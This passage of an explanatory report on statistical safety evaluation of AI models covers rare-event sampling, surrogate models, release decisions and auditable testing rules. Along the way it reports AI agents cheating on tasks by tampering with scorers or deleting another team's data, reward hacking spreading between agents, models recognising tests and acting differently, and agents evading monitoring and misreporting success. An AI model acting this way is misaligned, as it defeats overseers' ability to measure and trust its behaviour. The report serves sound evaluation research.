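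Eshra and colleagues looked for replies of at least 20,000 tokens and, on the open models, for endless repetition. Both behaviours waste money and computing power but do not give anyone dangerous help. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three stages with a probability of 10% each and a final stage with 33.5% put the probability of such a long reply at 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would have found about one such reply on average. In four configurations, the average of five RareTrap estimates agreed with plain sampling. The researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

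Reply length suits this method because a 5,000-token reply is recognisably partway to a 20,000-token one. Many dangerous outcomes have no such scale. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. An evaluator can clearly tell whether this happened, but there may be no natural score for how close a harmless run came to it. The evaluator could score a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, but the search would then also favour runs in which the agent issues the command without having permission to delete anything.

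The methods differ in what they vary and how much access they need:

| Method | What varies | Tested on | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Five open models | Model parameters |
| Yang and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Two models, up to 2.6 billion parameters | Model parameters, for retraining |
| Liu and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Open models, up to 8 billion parameters | Control of partial replies; activations for the best version |
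| Parulekar and Liu | Random texts | Models with one to four layers | Activations |
| Eshra and colleagues | Constructed prompts | Ten open models and two frontier models | Prompts and replies |
| Moss and colleagues | Operating conditions | Runway detector and test problems | Inputs and results |

A developer could provide all of this for its own models. However, no experiment that used a model's internals involved a frontier model, and the largest measured saving, a factor of 800, comes from models thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

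### From one prompt to real use

If D(c) is the share of real uses that begin with prompt *c*, including any earlier conversation, the probability of harm per use is

P(harm) = Σ_c D(c) · P(harm | c)

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to harm, and every other prompt has a one in a billion chance. The overall probability is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the few risky prompts. If the test set contains none of them, the estimate will be 1,000 times too low, however precisely the evaluator measures the risk of each prompt in it. If risky prompts are ten times as common in real use as the evaluator assumes, the true risk is ten times as high.

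In Eshra and colleagues' experiments, changing how the prompts were built changed the estimate by a factor of up to 100. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, the probability of an overlong reply was 55% with prompts built from the model's own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from another model's. They present the results as a controlled comparison between models, not as rates in real use. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which suggests that the prompts do not much resemble ordinary requests.

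*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to prompts. The method estimates which questions a model tends to get wrong, samples those more often and reweights the results. At error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, the standard error was about 1% of the rate. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs to match that precision at the 0.01% rate. The reweighting works because the benchmark defines how often each question should occur, but nobody has such a definition for real use.

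Angell and colleagues tried to predict the risk of prompts they had not tested. If F(t) is the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at most *t*, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds *t* is

1 − F(t)^n

If 0.1% of prompts are above the threshold, for example, the chance of finding at least one among 1,000 is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, and their estimate predicted the riskiest prompts among the other 70% well. They split the prompts at random, so different wordings of the same request could fall on both sides, which makes the task easier than predicting the risk of new requests. They also estimated F from only about 2,300 prompts, so their result is little evidence about a dangerous prompt that turns up once in a million.

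Past conversations are the most direct evidence of what people ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how a developer can take conversations with a recent model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. The developer can then look for new kinds of misbehaviour, estimate how common each is, and check the predictions against real use after release. Eshra and colleagues, who attribute this method to OpenAI, note that it is less precise for rare events. If 100,000 replays show no misbehaviour, the 3/n rule excludes only rates above 3 in 100,000, and that rate would still produce 30,000 events in a billion uses.

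A developer could combine the two approaches by replaying past conversations and using importance sampling for the replies to the riskiest ones. To keep the estimate unbiased, it would also have to give every other conversation some chance of selection. Outside evaluators would need access to the conversations to do this. The estimate would still depend on how people used the previous model, and a new model may attract different users or work with new tools. Because the earlier turns stay fixed, a replay also cannot show where the new model would have led the conversation.

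An average over ordinary use does not measure the risk of deliberate misuse, because an attacker chooses the prompt and can send it repeatedly. If a prompt produces a harmful reply one time in 10,000, an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The risk depends on how often the most dangerous prompt attackers can find produces a harmful reply, and on how many attempts the developer's safeguards allow. Evaluators can use importance sampling to estimate the probability for any prompt they think of, and can test the safeguards to measure the number of attempts, but past conversations do not include attacks that nobody has tried yet.

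## When the surrogate's past data mislead

Past data can mislead evaluators about the model as well as about its attackers. The fourth premise is that an evaluator can use a surrogate to save runs and still reach a sound decision. This requires the new model to resemble the earlier models that supplied the data, and to behave similarly in tests and in use.

### Confident and wrong

A statistical model is *misspecified* if no choice of its unknown values reproduces the real process. Every surrogate is misspecified to some degree, and this often does little harm because new runs correct it. But an adaptive method uses the surrogate to choose the new runs, so it may never choose the runs that would reveal the mistake.

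Suppose 90% of the tasks in a test are ordinary and 10% give the agent access to a payment system. Earlier models failed only 1% of the payment tasks, and the surrogate treats their record as equivalent to 200 runs of the new model. In fact, the new model fails 10% of the ordinary tasks and 60% of the payment tasks, or 15% overall. The method chooses the run that is expected to reduce the variance of the overall failure rate the most. For a group of tasks, this reduction is

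w² · Var(θ) / (N + 1)

where *w* is the group's share of the test, Var(θ) is the current variance of its failure rate, and *N* is the number of runs behind the estimate, including those that the prior stands for. The reduction is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for a payment task and 0.073/N² for an ordinary one. The method would therefore make about 5,450 runs on ordinary tasks before it tried a single payment task. After 500 runs, it would estimate an overall failure rate of 9.1% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the true rate would be almost five standard deviations away.

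A Gaussian process can be overconfident because its variance formula uses the inputs of the completed runs but not their results, so a series of surprising results leaves the stated uncertainty unchanged unless the user re-estimates the correlations.

More data may not help either. By a standard result in Bayesian statistics, the posterior of a misspecified model settles, under mild conditions, on the values that fit best on average over the runs made:

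θ* = argmin_θ Σ_r w(r) · KL(p_r ‖ p_θ,r)

Here w(r) is the share of runs of type *r*, p_r is the true distribution of their results, and p_θ,r is the distribution the model predicts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the prediction fits. A surrogate that fits a single failure rate to all tasks converges to 35% if half of the runs are payment tasks and to 11% if 2% of them are. The true rate is 15%, so the error depends on how the acquisition function divided the runs.

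Good results on simulated data do not rule out this kind of error, as Gorecki and colleagues' warning about their epilepsy test implies. Real earlier scores can be just as misleading, as happened with ProEval's badly matched models.

### How much one model reveals about another

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

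| AI model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so a surrogate fitted to all of these models would at least start with a wide range of possible rates. Data on only a few closely related models are more dangerous because they can make the surrogate too certain. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, although the estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%). Data from the older model would have made the newer one look worse than it was.

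If the change had gone the other way, the same surrogate could have led the developer to release a model that exceeded its limit. Suppose the old model cheats in 4.1% of runs, the new one cheats in 14%, and the developer's limit is 10%. If the surrogate counts the old model's record as 200 runs and the new model then cheats in 7 of 50, the estimated rate is 6.1%. The limit is more than two standard deviations above this estimate, so the developer would release the model with some confidence.

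Results on one test of cheating may also poorly predict results on another. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but the blogger peralice found cheating in about 10% of Fable 5.2's runs and 30% of Opus 5.5's on a different set of tasks (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026).

Cheating rates can differ even more between audits. Earlier audits of hacking tests found cheating in 0.3% of one set of logs and in 3.4% of the successful runs in another study. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes. Counting those passes as failures lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%, so a surrogate fitted to the raw scores would have learned a mixture of hacking skill and tendency to cheat. The measured rate also depends on the detector. UK AISI checks its automated monitor against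 cases people have identified by hand and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

Developers also make informal predictions of this kind when they judge a new model by comparison with an earlier one, and these predictions can be wrong if the earlier model was misjudged. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports the model's test results, assesses its alignment risk partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had rated as very low. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk as low instead of very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

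Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, doubts that assessing each model as a modest improvement on the last would catch a sudden change in biological risk in advance. Small changes can also add up. If a developer accepts every model whose failure rate is at most 20% higher than its predecessor's, the rate can grow sixfold over ten releases. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

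The same model can behave differently in a group than it does alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Data from agents working alone would therefore badly underestimate cheating in a team. The runs in a team test are also not independent, so a binomial formula would overstate the precision of the estimated cheating rate.

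### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use to measure this ability in 12 models. They asked the models yes-or-no questions about where each transcript came from and scored the transcript by the share of answers pointing to a test. They then measured how often a random test transcript would score higher than a random transcript of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

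The 12 models reached between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed-model families, with Anthropic's rising from 0.76 to 0.89 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, but it is now several releases old, so current models may well do better.

Questions that reveal one model's ability to recognise tests can reveal little of another's, so Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model separately. They also found that, for transcripts of real use, differences between the models that wrote them explained 11% of the variation in scores, so a comparison that ignores this would partly measure writing style. Because the questions prompt a model to consider whether it is being tested, the results show what it can recognise when asked, not how often it considers the matter or acts on it.

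System cards have some evidence about what models do unasked. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely separated tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal state in audit transcripts. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant a connection between awareness of a test and a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that the card hardly estimates whether awareness made the behaviour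 better or worse, or by how much.

Counting how often models mention being tested can lead to a different conclusion. Forkast reports that in Apollo Research's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may only have written about them less often.

For a release decision, how test awareness affects a model's behaviour matters more than whether the model recognises a test, and the findings on behaviour conflict. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that when reasoning models say they are being tested,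 it has little effect on what they do.

In a quick experiment that peralice calls tentative, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the model was told in one added sentence that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, but if the result holds more widely, an evaluator who relied on Fable 5.1's record would underestimate the sentence's effect on Fable 5.2.

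Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compares agents' decisions during long test tasks with similar decisions in real use, when the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling them that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose of the test raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. The sentence in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had such a large effect.

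### The release example with hidden danger

A gap between tests and use is a *shared error*, because it affects every run in the same direction. The variance of an estimate from *n* runs is then

Var = (shared error)² + (random error)² / n

Suppose the failure rate in tests typically differs from the rate in use by 5 percentage points, and a single run has a standard deviation of 50 points. The total error is about 7.1 points with 100 runs and still 5.0 with 10,000, because all the runs share the 5-point error. Paying for 9,900 more runs of the same kind would therefore be a poor use of money. Shared error is a reason to do fewer runs, but also to trust the result less.

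Hidden danger does more damage in the release example, where one test was worth 4.1 to a developer with a 10% prior chance of danger. Let *h* be the share of dangerous models that pass the test every time. The test still catches 80% of the other dangerous models. If the developer releases the model after a pass, the value of one test is

0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × [h + (1 − h) × 0.2] × 200 = 4.1 − 16h

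This falls to zero when *h* is about 26%. Beyond that point, the developer should hold the model back even after a pass, so the test has no value.

Now let the developer repeat the test many times and go by the majority of the results. Repetition removes the random errors, so every safe model passes and every openly dangerous one fails. The hidden ones still pass. The value of the whole series is 9 − 20h, again with a minimum of zero:

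| Dangerous models that always pass | Chance of danger after one pass | Value of one test | Chance of danger after passing many repeats | Value of many repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.1 | 0% | 9 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 2.5 | 1.1% | 7 |
| 25% | 4.7% | 0.1 | 2.7% | 4 |
| 50% | 6.9% | 0 | 5.3% | 0 |

Release is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 4.8%. If half of the dangerous models always pass, even unlimited repeats of the evaluation leave that chance at 5.3%, so no number of repeats would justify release.

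A developer could treat a long record without flags as evidence of hidden danger only if it knew that hidden danger never triggers a flag. Such a record would then be suspicious because the test flags safe models one time in ten. If the test flags models with hidden danger as often as safe ones, the two kinds of record are indistinguishable.

None of the measurements of evaluation awareness gives a value for *h*. A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Also, the 43% for Mythos 5.2 is a share of transcripts from one model, while *h* is a share of dangerous models. Developers therefore have to guess *h*, and the choice between 10% and 50% determines whether the formula gives testing any value.

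A gap in the direction that Hsu and Arnesen found is less dangerous, but it still makes the test less valuable. If the test flagged 40% of safe models instead of 10%, with no hidden danger, its value would fall from 4.1 to 1.4, because the developer would hold back many safe models.

### Random runs and checks on the surrogate

An evaluator can guard against a wrong surrogate by reserving some runs for tasks chosen at random. In the payment example, suppose the evaluator reserves 50 of the 500 runs. About five of them will be payment tasks, and the agent will fail about three. If the failure rate on payment tasks were 1%, as the surrogate predicts, only about one in 850 such samples would contain two or more payment failures, so seeing that many would suggest that the surrogate is wrong. At the true rate of 60%, the chance of seeing at least two is 81%.

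The evaluator has to compare the surrogate's predictions with the observed results separately for each kind of task. Across all 50 random runs, the surrogate would predict four or five failures and the evaluator would see seven or eight, a difference that could easily be chance. There is also a 61% chance that the 50 runs would entirely miss a group of tasks that makes up 1% of the test.

The evaluator can also check the old data without any new runs by predicting the latest tested model's results from those of earlier models and measuring the error. That error indicates how much weight to give the old record when evaluating the next model. If failure rates typically change by 10 points between versions, a predecessor's rate of 4.1% should count as only about three runs, even if thousands of runs produced it. In the example with 7 cheats in 50 runs, the estimate would then be 13.4% instead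 of 6.1%, and the developer would correctly hold the model back, but most of the saving from the old data would be lost.

None of these checks can detect whether a model behaves differently in tests than in use. If a model behaves well in every test, the random runs will match the surrogate's predictions even if the model behaves badly in use.

### When to withhold a result

Evaluators can also decline to give an estimate when a new model is too unlike its predecessors or when it seems to recognise the test. ProEval already declines in the first case. As an example of the second, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model often said that it was being tested, and the set consisted of many similar variants of only three scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust the results to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting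 Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment for a similar reason.

Abstaining is honest, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. In the release example, a developer without a result should hold the model back, which gives up the 4.1 that a sound test would have been worth. Releasing the model without a result has an expected utility of −11. Abstention would also be most common for the models that differ most from earlier ones, and these are often the ones that most need assessment.

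### Evidence that fails in different ways

A weak test with different errors can be worth more than any number of repeats. Suppose half of the dangerous models always pass the original test, and a second method, such as an examination of the model's internals, catches 60% of all dangerous models, hidden or not. It wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Used alone, the second method is worth only 0.1. If the developer releases the model only after it passes both, and the errors are otherwise independent, the pair is worth

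0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 200 = 2.5

A model that passes both tests has a 3.2% chance of being dangerous. This calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which is hard to establish without a collection of models known to be dangerous. Examining a model's internals also requires access that many outside evaluators lack.

Behaviour in real use is another source of evidence. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and of agents misrepresenting success in a similar share. OpenAI built new tests from failures observed in an internal deployment, and found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in use. This evidence is available only once a model is in use, so it is more helpful for a limited release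 or for the next model than for a first decision.

Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and use. A developer could then subtract the gap measured on earlier models from a new model's test results. This correction assumes that the new model has a similar gap, but the contrast between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is a reason to doubt that.

### Rules that an outsider can audit

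In adaptive testing, the evaluator chooses the prior, the acquisition function, the stopping rule and which earlier models supply the data. A developer who wants to release a model could try several combinations and report the most favourable. If each of five analyses had an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would clear it would be 23%. Real analyses of the same runs would be correlated, so the figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

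The developer can prevent this by fixing the choices before the first run and giving a copy to an outsider. The copy would include the surrogate's code and data, the random seed, the share of random runs, and the conditions for stopping or abstaining. If the developer also logs the surrogate's prediction before each run, the outsider can replay the selection and check that every run was the one the rules required. Vaid similarly fixed the plans for all 17 experiments in advance.

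Publishing the tasks themselves would create a different problem, because developers could train on them. Gray Swan therefore keeps its tasks private and publishes only the results, all of them. An auditor could hold the tasks in confidence, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

Fixed rules can also get in the way of a good investigation. An evaluator who notices something alarming in the tenth run should follow it up, even if the plan calls for a different task. These extra runs can be made outside the plan and reported separately. They could be enough to stop a release, since one clear example of serious harm can justify that even if the sample is biased. But they should not count towards clearing a model, because the evaluator chose them after seeing earlier results.
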